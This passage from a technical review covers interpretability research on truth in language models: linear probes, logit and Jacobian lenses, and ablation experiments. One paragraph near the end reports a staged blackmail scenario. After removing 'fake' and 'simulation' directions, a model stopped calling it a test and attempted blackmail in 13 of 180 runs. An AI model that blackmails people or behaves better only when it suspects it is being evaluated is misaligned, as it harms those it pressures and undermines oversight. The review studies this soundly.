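The same set-up connects contradiction with surprisal. If $x$ and $y$ can't both be true, no such speaker ever says both, so $p(xy)=0$ and the surprisal of $y$ after $x$ is infinite. Real text contains quotations, disputes, fiction and changes of mind, so contradictions are improbable but not impossible. A high but finite surprisal could therefore come from a contradiction or from a consistent but unexpected remark, such as one about barometers.

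People don't choose true sentences at random, and they rarely repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a second result for speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. If $\$$ marks the end of a text, then for these speakers

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}.$$

If $x$ entails $y$, then saying $y$ after $x$ tells the listener nothing new, just as repeating $y$ does. The probability of saying $y$ rather than stopping then depends only on the effort of saying $y$, which is the same in both cases.

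The proof assumes that speakers are sincere, that the listener fully absorbs everything said so far, and that the effort of a text is the sum of the efforts of its sentences. It also assumes a language model whose probabilities are exactly right. Even small errors matter because the equation compares rare texts, including texts that repeat a sentence word for word. Merrill and colleagues estimate that an approximate test based on counting sentences in a corpus would need about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3, to handle four-word sentences, and about $10^{17}$ to handle ten-word sentences. They partly recovered entailment by training simple models of short word sequences on artificial data from speakers of the assumed kind, but they doubted that the neural models of 2022 estimated the probabilities of rare texts well enough.

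The theorem counters the objection that a system trained only on text cannot, in principle, have access to entailment. It does not imply that any layer has a direction for entailment, because the test combines the probabilities of four separate texts, and a model could assign all four probabilities correctly without comparing them.

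## What trained probes find that word decodings miss

A lens can show a truth value only if the model stores it along the directions of words such as "true" and "false". To train a probe, researchers label a set of statements as true or false and search the hidden states for any direction that separates the two groups, whether or not that direction corresponds to a word.

### How to train a truth probe

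Researchers run each labelled statement through the model and save the hidden state at one layer and one position, usually the last token. They then look for a list of weights $\theta$ and a constant $b$ such that the score

$$s(h)=\theta\cdot h+b$$

is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Logistic regression, a common method, converts the score into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones:

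$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}.$$

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, with an average of $(3,1)$ for true statements and $(1,1)$ for false ones. The direction from false to true is $(2,0)$, so only the first coordinate matters. The probe classifies a new statement at $(2.6,4)$ as true because 2.6 is above 2, the midpoint between 1 and 3.

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, so some mixture of word directions can generally reproduce any direction a probe finds. But nobody could read a mixture of thousands of words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues therefore approximated each hidden state with a small number of Jacobian-lens directions, typically about 25, with no negative weights. These directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden states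 beyond what the same number of random directions explained. The share was no higher for concepts that have a name. When they took hidden states from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept and subtracted the average for other concepts, word directions explained a median of 6 to 7 per cent of what was left.

The share of variance doesn't measure importance, and a truth value needs only one direction, which could easily lie in the readable part. But many properties could lie outside that part. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own line at roughly the right place. It had to track the length to do that, yet no numbers appeared near the top of the lens's lists. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the line's length instead, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt.

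### From city names to Spanish vocabulary

Azaria and Mitchell trained one of the first truth probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They compiled the 6,084 statements that Lee and Yoshinaga later used for their lens trajectories. For five of the six topics, they used a table entry to write a true statement, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one by substituting the value from another row. For the sixth, ChatGPT generated well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

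Their probe was a small neural network, not a single direction. As in Lee and Yoshinaga's later experiment, they tested the probe each time on the one topic left out of its training. On OPT-6.7b, which has 32 layers, the 20th was the best of the five layers they tried, with an average accuracy of 71 per cent. The last layer gave 64 per cent. Accuracy by topic ranged from 61 per cent for animals to 81 per cent for cities. On Llama-2-7B, the average reached 83 per cent.

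When Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it whether a new statement was true, it was right only 54 per cent of the time, so its hidden states held information that its answers did not show. A network of the same design as their probe, trained on sentence vectors from the older model BERT, also scored only 54 per cent. BERT's vectors contain a great deal of information about wording, so this network would probably have learned any surface cue that worked across topics.

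But Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these probes failed on statements containing "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with simpler statements and stricter tests. Their datasets included 1,496 statements about the locations of cities, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words and 1,980 of the form "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", along with versions that negated or reversed them. They took LLaMA-13B's hidden states at layer 13, at the full stop ending each statement.

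Some probes transferred between nearly unrelated topics. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with at least 92 per cent accuracy, whichever training method the researchers used. But a probe trained on "larger than" did badly on "smaller than", and one trained on cities did badly on the same statements with "not" added. The truth directions for cities and for negated cities were roughly at right angles.

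Marks and Tegmark favor the explanation that the model represents both truth and other features that correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others. In the table, the other feature is whether the city and the country belong together.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| "Beijing is in China" | +1 | +1 |
| "Beijing is in Japan" | −1 | −1 |
| "Beijing is not in Japan" | +1 | −1 |
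| "Beijing is not in China" | −1 | +1 |

The difference in means is $(2,2)$ for the first two statements and $(2,-2)$ for the last two. These directions are at right angles, because $2\times2+2\times(-2)=0$, and each mixes truth and association equally. Pooling all four statements cancels the association and leaves $(2,0)$, which is truth alone. If this explanation is right, training on statements together with their opposites should produce better probes, and it did.

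The order in which the pattern develops also fits this explanation. At layer 8 of LLaMA-13B, the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite, as they would be if the model had so far encoded only the association. By layer 10 they were at right angles. The results don't rule out every alternative, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge some uncertainty about which explanation is right.

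### False sentences that are likely text

The association column also roughly indicates how probable a sentence is as text. "Beijing is not in China" is false, but "China" is a natural word to follow "Beijing". LLaMA-13B's top prediction after "China is not a country in" is "Asia", which makes the sentence false. The model also gives the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". A probe trained only on plain statements about cities could therefore be measuring probability instead of truth, and testing it on more statements of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

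To measure this confound, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either LLaMA-13B's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. These probes did better than chance on some of the true–false datasets. They did poorly on the negated statements, where truth and probability are negatively correlated, and on the number comparisons, where the two are nearly unrelated. The truth probes did better, so they must have used something other than text probability.

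As Herrmann and Levinstein warned about test sets of settled facts, however, these statements can't separate truth from common belief.

### Pushing a statement from true to false

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their directions affect the model's verdicts. They gave LLaMA-13B a few Spanish words with translations, each followed by "This statement is: TRUE" or "FALSE", and then a new translation to judge. To find the relevant hidden states, they replaced those from a prompt with a false translation, one at a time, with those from a prompt with a true translation.

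Late hidden states at the end of the prompt had a large effect, but they only encoded the answer the model was about to give. Their top words under the logit lens were "true", "True" and "TRUE", so a probe would reveal little more there. Hidden states in layers 7 to 13 at the end of the statement also mattered, and Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model computes the truth value there. At that position, they added a truth direction for false statements and subtracted it for true ones.

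Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the size of the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. The measure for true statements is the mirror image. The table gives the results for LLaMA-13B. None of the directions came from Spanish vocabulary.

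| Training data for the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | difference in means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and their negations | difference in means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference in means | 0.61 | 0.60 |

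The strongest edit moved the model's average verdict on true statements from "TRUE" with 77 per cent probability to "FALSE" with 92 per cent. Directions from difference in means worked much better than those from logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark had expected this, because logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the training examples, and that boundary can tilt away from the direction of truth when another feature overlaps with that direction.

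They take the smaller effects in the last two rows as evidence that the model represents more than text probability. The effects are smaller within each method, but the text-probability direction from difference in means had a larger effect than the truth direction that logistic regression found on cities, in LLaMA-2-13B as well. Pushing a hidden state towards "likely text" can evidently make the model more inclined to answer "TRUE", so the flipped verdicts are weaker evidence of a specific truth direction than the transfer to negated statements is.

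### How a truth direction could arise from text

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why training on text might produce such a direction. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, then a model that encodes whether the last statement was true can better predict the next one. For example, "the Earth is flat" becomes more likely after a sentence that calls the moon landing a hoax.

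The evidence from real text comes from news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true, certainly false or something in between. About 2.1 per cent of the events with a certain label were false. If false events were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be false 0.044 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 per cent. This is rather indirect evidence about false statements, because "certainly false" here means that the article presents the event as not having happened. The sentence "The talks did not take place" contains such an event but may be true.

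The main argument comes from a very small model. Each training text has four tokens, such as "France Paris Italy Rome": a subject, its attribute, another subject and another attribute. In a share $\rho$ of the texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart after the first pair has an advantage in predicting the fourth token. With a large number of possible attributes, this is worth

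$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per text. That is 1 bit if half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are.

The model has one attention layer, which combines contributions from the tokens so far. With equal weights, "France" contributes the attribute it predicts minus itself, and "Paris" contributes the subject it belongs to minus itself. For a true pair everything cancels:

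$$(\text{Paris}-\text{France})+(\text{France}-\text{Paris})=0.$$

For "France Rome" the sum is $(\text{Paris}-\text{France})+(\text{Italy}-\text{Rome})$, and none of the four terms cancel. The hidden state is therefore longer after a false pair than after a true one. Normalisation divides the state by its length, which shrinks the prediction for the next attribute and makes the model less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, a linear probe can separate true from false pairs at the attribute with the normalisation step but not without it.

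This model's vocabulary consists entirely of subjects and attributes, so a lens applied to it could never show "true" or "false". The only trace of the truth value would be a flatter spread of scores after a false pair. A probe still finds the truth value, but "true" here means only that the attribute usually accompanies the subject in the training data, so an often-repeated myth would count as true.

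When the researchers trained a slightly richer version with 99 per cent true texts, it learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute even after a false pair. A linear probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, quite abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. The second phase began later when a larger share of the texts were true, and never began when all of them were. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences with matching truth values went through the same phases.

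Large models are too different for the mechanism to carry over directly, and Ravfogel and colleagues call it one possible route. They did find the predicted behaviour in Llama-3-8B, where the correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a difference-in-means truth direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable again.

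### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes sort every statement into one of two classes, true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise this, and treat statements about invented places such as Staakess as neither. They also criticise the common assumptions that the researcher's labels match the model's knowledge and that the last token encodes whether the statement is true. A probe score halfway between true and false could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

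Their alternative trains three linear probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and combines the scores into three probabilities. Training treats a statement as a collection of hidden states, one per token, and assumes only that some of them carry the signal. Conformal prediction then turns the scores into a set of labels that includes the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent. A set with one label indicates a confident prediction, while a set with several indicates uncertainty.

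The researchers compared this method with older ones on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Two-class probes did moderately well on the last token but transferred poorly to other topics, and they often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. The new probe transferred best. Shifting hidden states along its "true" direction also had the largest effect on the model's output, measured by comparing the correct completion with a random one. Another probe's direction had almost as much effect (0.41 against 0.44 on the researchers' scale) even though that probe transferred poorly, so a direction can affect the output without being a reliable guide to truth.

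The invented names are a weak point, because a probe could learn to recognise unfamiliar strings such as "Kharter" and "Staakess" instead of the model's lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that future work should use more natural examples. Testing the probe on real but obscure places would be one way to check.

They also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, and concluded that models don't encode truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis. Having three classes could explain part of this result. Suppose true statements average $(1,0)$, false ones $(-1,0)$ and the rest $(0,1.73)$, so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. If we subtract from the "true" and "false" averages the average of the other two classes, we get $(1.5,-0.87)$ for "true" and $(-1.5,-0.87)$ for "false". Their cosine is $-0.5$, not $-1$, because both directions also point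 away from the third class.

The case for a third class doesn't depend on that conclusion. It also applies to lenses, where a true–false margin near zero could mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the model has no information about the statement.

### Typos, paraphrases and long conversations

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether probes can still detect truth when statements are worded unusually. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They used ten models and four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so a drop in performance means that truth is harder to extract from the hidden states, not just that a probe trained on the original wording no longer works.

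On the original statements from Azaria and Mitchell, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell steadily as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text less probable under the model. Translation lowered it more than the small change in probability would suggest. The decline was just as steep for questions the model normally answers correctly, and the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, was the least robust. Some of the loss may occur because a bad enough typo in a city's name removes the fact along with the familiar wording.

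Adding "not" to a statement made almost no difference to the retrained probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negation came from the probes' training, not from the hidden states, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results.

A fixed direction can do far worse. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction" in five models on reworded questions without retraining it. The AUC fell from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing single words lowered it about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. Something else about the test may have contributed, because the lighter changes should have done less damage if wording were the whole explanation.

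A conversation can reverse a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with general yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They used the hidden state at the answer "Yes" or "No", and included opposite-day prompts in the training data so that the probe would not just track which answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed a conversation in which the assistant praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

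The probe still separated right from wrong answers to general questions, but it now rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 per cent to zero. When two copies of a model debated whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side the model was arguing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, as did conversations with the smallest model tested.

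When an unchanged probe gives a different reading later in a conversation, either the model's assessment has changed or the model now stores it differently. *Not One Belief* (2026) has the same ambiguity because it also fits a probe on the first turn and keeps it fixed. Lampinen and colleagues' results on general questions stayed stable, so the model probably didn't change how it stores all its assessments in their case. They interpret the reversal as role-play. If so, the probe tracks what is true for the character the model is playing, which is closer to truth within a story than to truth in the world.

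### Where the word "true" comes from

In all of this work, the researchers choose the word "true" to name what the probe finds. Marks and Tegmark would have obtained the same directions and the same accuracy if they had named the same column of labels "what educated people believe". A lens takes the word from the model's own vocabulary, which makes the name less arbitrary, but it can miss a truth value that is not tied to a word, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' small model.

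A successful probe shows that hidden states differ between true and false statements, even where the lens output includes no relevant words. It doesn't confirm that a decoded "false" refers to that difference. Lee and Yoshinaga found that probes and lens trajectories were about equally accurate, but this doesn't confirm it either, because they trained a classifier on labels in both cases.

One could connect the two methods by splitting a truth probe into word directions. Gurnee and colleagues did this with probes for unstated intermediate steps, such as "China" in a question about an unnamed country, and found that 25 word directions typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of a probe. If the top words for a truth probe were "true" and "correct", that would support calling it a truth probe, whereas "famous", "common" or "likely" would suggest that it had learned something else.

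## Whether the model uses what is decoded

If a truth probe split into word directions such as "true" and "correct", researchers could label it, but they still wouldn't know whether later layers use the probe's direction. To find out, they would have to edit the hidden state, as Marks and Tegmark, Bertolazzi and colleagues, and Phan and colleagues did with directions built from examples. A lens makes such tests easier because it supplies a direction for every token in the vocabulary.

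### Three ways to edit a hidden state

Let $v_t$ be the lens direction of token $t$ at a given layer. With the Jacobian lens, this is the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues add, remove and swap such directions. Adding one with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$h\;\mapsto\;h+\alpha\,v_t.$$

Ablation subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. If $\hat v_t$ is $v_t$ scaled to length one,

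$$h\;\mapsto\;h-\langle h,\hat v_t\rangle\,\hat v_t.$$

A swap exchanges the amounts of two tokens $s$ and $t$ and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. Let $V$ be the matrix with columns $v_s$ and $v_t$. Its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the mixture of the two directions that comes closest to the hidden state, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts:

$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h\;\mapsto\;h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

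Suppose the direction for "false" is $(1,0,0)$ and the direction for "true" is $(0.6,0.8,0)$. They overlap because both are verdict words. A hidden state with two units of "false", one unit of "true" and something unrelated in the third coordinate is $(2.6,0.8,5)$. Swapping the amounts of "false" and "true" gives $(2.2,1.6,5)$. Ablating "false" instead gives $(0,0.8,5)$. This also lowers the score of "true" (its dot product with the hidden state) from 2.2 to 0.64, so removing one verdict word can weaken its opposite.

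Any large enough edit can change an output, so all three need controls. For an addition, the controls can be a random direction and the direction of an unrelated word, both added at the same length. For an ablation, a fair control changes the hidden state by as much as the real ablation did. Matching the direction's length is not enough, because the formula rescales the direction, and the size of the change depends on how much of the hidden state lies along it. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/64 of a hidden state's length, so removing it has almost no effect.

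Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to name a country other than the one a sentence implied. After they removed "France" in the earlier middle layers, the model was about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. As a control, they made an equally large change along the direction of another item in the same category, which raised the error rate much less.

A swap should also produce a particular new answer, which a random disturbance would rarely do. After replacing "France" with "China", the model should answer "Beijing" when asked for the capital and "Chinese" when asked for the language. Swapping two unrelated words, with a change of the same size, would show how often the answer changes anyway.

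### From soccer to rugby, and from spiders to ants

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. In one trial the model chose soccer. They replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, and the model answered "Rugby". Every replacement they used had been outside the model's ten most likely answers before the swap, and the swap moved it into the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

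They then repeated the experiment with their concept vectors from the "Tell me about" prompts, made without the lens. They split each vector into a part that 16 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder, and scaled all the edits to the same size. Swapping the lens-readable part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder, although the remainder held most of the vector's variance. Even that small effect disappeared when they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, which stopped later layers from writing the concept back in.

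The method itself guarantees part of this result. Apart from normalisation, the lens score of a token is $\langle v_t,h\rangle$, and adding the token's direction always raises it:

$$\langle v_t,\,h+\alpha v_t\rangle-\langle v_t,\,h\rangle=\alpha\,\lVert v_t\rVert^2>0\quad\text{for }\alpha>0.$$

The Jacobian lens averages the effects of small changes on the output, so adding the direction for "Rugby" should make the model more likely to say "Rugby", and the remainder should have little effect on the answer. The experiment shows that this average still holds for large edits in particular prompts.

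Questions with an unstated step provide less circular evidence. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. The direction for "ant" is derived from effects on the word "ant", not on "6". Across 50 such questions, such swaps made the expected new answer rank first in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent on Haiku 4.5. The direction for "ant" might still partly encode "6", but swaps of the unstated step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swaps of the answer itself. This suggests that later layers use the animal to retrieve the number of legs.

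A word can also appear clearly in the lens but have no effect on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a language that the text never named, and swapped that language for another in the model's activations while it processed the question. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the same language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and when they inserted a French sentence and asked whether the language changed partway through, it still answered "Yes".

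"Spanish" appeared in the lens output about equally often in all of these tasks, so the model could detect a mismatch between two parts of a text without relying on the decoded word. Similarly, it might detect a false statement without relying on a decoded "false".

### Presupposed falsehoods in Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) deals more directly with truth. It studies Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 32-layer model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. Davide and Collovà turned 25 facts into falsehoods and put each falsehood into five kinds of Italian prompt. One kind presupposed the falsehood, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four attributed it to a made-up source, appealed to general agreement, stated it as a premise, or asked a leading question.

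The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt presupposed it. It did so for four facts after the appeal to agreement, three after the made-up source, three after the stated premise and one after the leading question. It made no errors on 20 control prompts with true premises.

The large gap between the framings could come from the question as much as from the presupposition. Davide and Collovà say that the framings differed only in how they asserted the falsehood, but in the other kinds of prompt the question is about the true name, while in most of the presupposing prompts it is about something else, such as London's population. To correct the falsehood when answering the question about London, a model has to add information that the question doesn't call for.

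For the 29 errors, they checked whether the true name ("Paris", for instance) was among the lens's top ten words in any of layers 19 to 29. They also trained a linear probe on 640 prompts about 64 other facts to tell true premises from false ones.

| Method | Layers read | Detected in 29 errors | False positives on 20 true premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 19–29 | 25 | not reported |
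| Logit lens | 19–29 | 21 | not reported |
| Trained probe | 28 | 14 | 5 |
| Trained probe, at its best layer | 10 | 18 | 4 |

The lens detections are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. Davide and Collovà leave it out because a lens gives ranks instead of decisions, but they do make a decision when they count a word as detected if it ranks in the top ten. The top ten words at each of 11 layers can include up to 110 different words at a single position, and "capital of France" might well bring up several capitals. They mention that the Jacobian lens showed competing painters at 16 per cent of the model's depth on a question about the Mona Lisa. A suitable control would count how often a wrong name of the same kind, such as "Madrid" for the capital of France, also reaches the top ten.

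The plain logit lens did nearly as well as the Jacobian lens. In the four cases it missed, the true name was at ranks 17 to 21 instead of 8 or 9, and a difference of four cases is too small to be significant. The comparison with the probe is less direct, because the probe classifies the premise as true or false without being told the right name, while a researcher using the lens must already know to look for "Paris".

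### Taking "London" out

The Jacobian lens had shown the true name in 25 of the errors. For these, Davide and Collovà removed the false name's direction at every position in layers 19 to 29 and let the model answer again. Two people judged the results for the false name and for a random direction without knowing which edit had produced which answer. An automatic text check covered the other rows.

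| Direction removed | Answers corrected, of 25 | Outputs changed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |
| Trained probe | 0 | 3 |

Removing the false name also partly corrected five answers, left six unchanged and made three worse. The result clearly depends on the direction removed, but the controls are not matched in size. The random direction had the same length as the real one, but length does not affect an ablation. Removing the true name disturbed the output more than the other controls did, but only about half as often as removing the false name.

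The Jacobian correction was unnecessary for this step. By the automatic check, removing the logit-lens direction restored the true name in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the Jacobian lens. But Gurnee and colleagues found that on two-step questions in Claude, ablating Jacobian directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. The results probably differ because Davide and Collovà edited only about the last 40 per cent of the model, and the logit and Jacobian lenses have similar directions in late layers.

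The corrections have simpler explanations than the proposed one, that the model had been suppressing a truth and then released it. For example, with "London" gone from the hidden states, the question is close to "How many inhabitants does the capital of France have?", and a model can answer that with "Paris" even if "Paris" had never competed with "London".

The ablation also makes the word hard to write. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the true name's direction made the name disappear from 99 answers, while removing a random direction did so in three. With the true name's direction removed, one answer described the Mona Lisa as the work of "an Italian artist named Italian painter". If the model can't write "London", "Paris" is an obvious candidate to replace it. Blocking the word "London" only at the final output step would show how many corrections occur just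 because the model can't write the word.

The zero result for the probe is weaker evidence than it seems for Davide and Collovà's conclusion that the probe reads a real property that plays no causal role in the answer. If the direction marks a premise as false, the model needs it to correct the premise, so removing it where the model already fails to do so is unlikely to produce a correction. It would be more informative to remove the direction on prompts where the model does correct the falsehood, or to strengthen it on the 25 where it doesn't. Davide and Collovà also removed the direction only in layers 19 to 29, although the probe is most accurate at layer 10, and the model may already have used whatever the probe detects by layer 19.

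### The missing swap of "true" and "false"

"Paris" is an answer token, so decoding it from a prompt about London shows at most that a competing answer is present. Removing "London" shows that the answer depended on the false name. Neither result shows that the model encodes the premise as false.

Davide and Collovà did read verdict tokens in a separate experiment. In 20 pairs of prompts, a user made a claim and the model could agree or object. One prompt, in translation, was "I rechecked the sums: 1 + 3 makes five. Do you confirm?", and its twin had "four" in place of "five". They took the highest Jacobian-lens score among agreeing words $A$, such as *vero* ("true") and *corretto* ("correct"), and subtracted the highest among objecting words $B$, such as *falso* ("false") and *sbagliato* ("wrong"):

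$$m=\max_{t\in A}z_t-\max_{t\in B}z_t.$$

On average, this margin was 1.1 points lower for the problematic prompts than for their twins ($p=0.002$). The matched pairs make this a better-controlled verdict reading than most, but the user has asked for confirmation, so the margin may just reflect the reply the model is about to give. Davide and Collovà did not edit the hidden states in this experiment, and they propose ablating these word directions as future work.

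The closest experiment to editing verdict words is an ablation by Gurnee and colleagues in the staged blackmail scenario. They removed the directions of 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and the fragment "fals". The share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 called the scenario a test dropped from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180. The decoded words thus influenced behaviour that the model had not been asked to describe. However, they concern whether a situation is staged rather than whether a statement is true, and because all 28 directions were removed at once, the effect cannot be attributed to any single word. The paper gives no comparison with removing 28 unrelated words.

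Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Davide and Collovà report a test that swaps "true" and "false" themselves. A suitable prompt for this test would be: "The door is open. Anna says that the door is shut. Players who say something wrong get a red card, and the others get a green card. The colour of Anna's card is". The right answer is "red". One would swap "true" and "false" only at the end of Anna's claim, in the middle layers. The hidden state there can't contain the colour, because the rule about cards comes later.

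If the model uses the verdict, the swap should change "red" to "green". In half of the prompts, the colours would have the opposite meaning, so the same swap should change "green" to "red", which a push towards one colour couldn't do. The swap should also leave the answer to "Is the door open?" unchanged. If it didn't, the edit would have altered what the model represents about the door and not just its judgement of Anna's claim. A same-sized swap of two words unrelated to the verdict, such as "loud" and "quiet", should not change the answer to any of these prompts.

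### Readable directions with little effect

Two other papers from 2026 distinguish the information a probe can decode from the information that affects the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features first by how closely they aligned with the probe, and then by how strongly small changes in them affected the margin between "True" and "False".

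The two rankings had little in common. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe flipped 6 per cent of the model's answers. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 12 per cent, even though this changed the probe's reading less than a third as much and removed less than half as much of the hidden state. Removing 16 random features flipped under 1 per cent. The features that contribute most to a probe's direction are therefore not necessarily the ones that most affect the answer.

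The paper's title claims more than its results show. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole probe direction, 18 per cent of the answers flipped, so this probe does read something that affects the output. Even the features closest to the probe had several times the effect of random ones. When the features on both lists caused flips, these were almost always from "True" to "False" (86 out of 90 in one run). The features may carry evidence that a statement is true, but because the edit was at the last position before the answer, they may merely favour the word "True".

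Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested a property unrelated to truth. People take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is settled or still on paper. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction at layer 18 distinguished settled from unsettled outcomes, including in new prompts. Walsh and Barkett added this direction at several strengths, and also subtracted it, while the model chose a bet of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median bet did not change at any strength, and the average rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they added or subtracted the direction. They edited only the last position at one layer, so the model could still have taken the information from elsewhere.

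This is the usual reply to a failed intervention: the model may hold several copies of the same information. Suppose that coordinates $a$ and $b$ are both 1 when a statement is false and 0 when it is true, and that a later layer uses the larger of the two. For a false statement,

$$\max(a,b)=\max(1,1)=1,\qquad \max(0,1)=1,\qquad \max(0,0)=0.$$

Removing only $a$ or only $b$ changes nothing, although the model uses both. Attention can also fetch a copy of the information from an earlier position, and later layers can recompute it. In the card game, the model could compare Anna's claim with the first sentence again when it reaches the rule.

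Gurnee and colleagues found direct evidence that content can return in this way. Using their probes for unstated steps, they swapped only the part that lens directions could not reproduce. The swap changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, but in only 6 per cent when they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values. Most of the effect therefore came from later layers converting the edited part back into word directions.

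Redundancy could be used to explain away any null result, so it needs to be tested separately. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work, which says that an intervention must be complete, removing all the targeted information, and selective, leaving other information intact. To check completeness, researchers can train a new probe on the hidden states after the ablation, including those at later layers and positions. If the new probe still separates true from false statements, the ablation left a copy of the information behind. If the probe's accuracy falls to chance and the model's behaviour stays the same, redundancy is no longer a good explanation.

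Adding a direction can also show that the model uses it when removing it has no effect. In the example, a true statement has $a=b=0$, and raising $a$ to 1 changes the result from 0 to 1, even though removing $a$ from a false statement had no effect. If the later layer used the smaller of the two coordinates instead, removing $a$ from a false statement would change the result, but raising it on a true one would not. Davide and Collovà only removed their probe's direction, so the obvious next experiment is to add it on the falsehoods that Minerva accepted.
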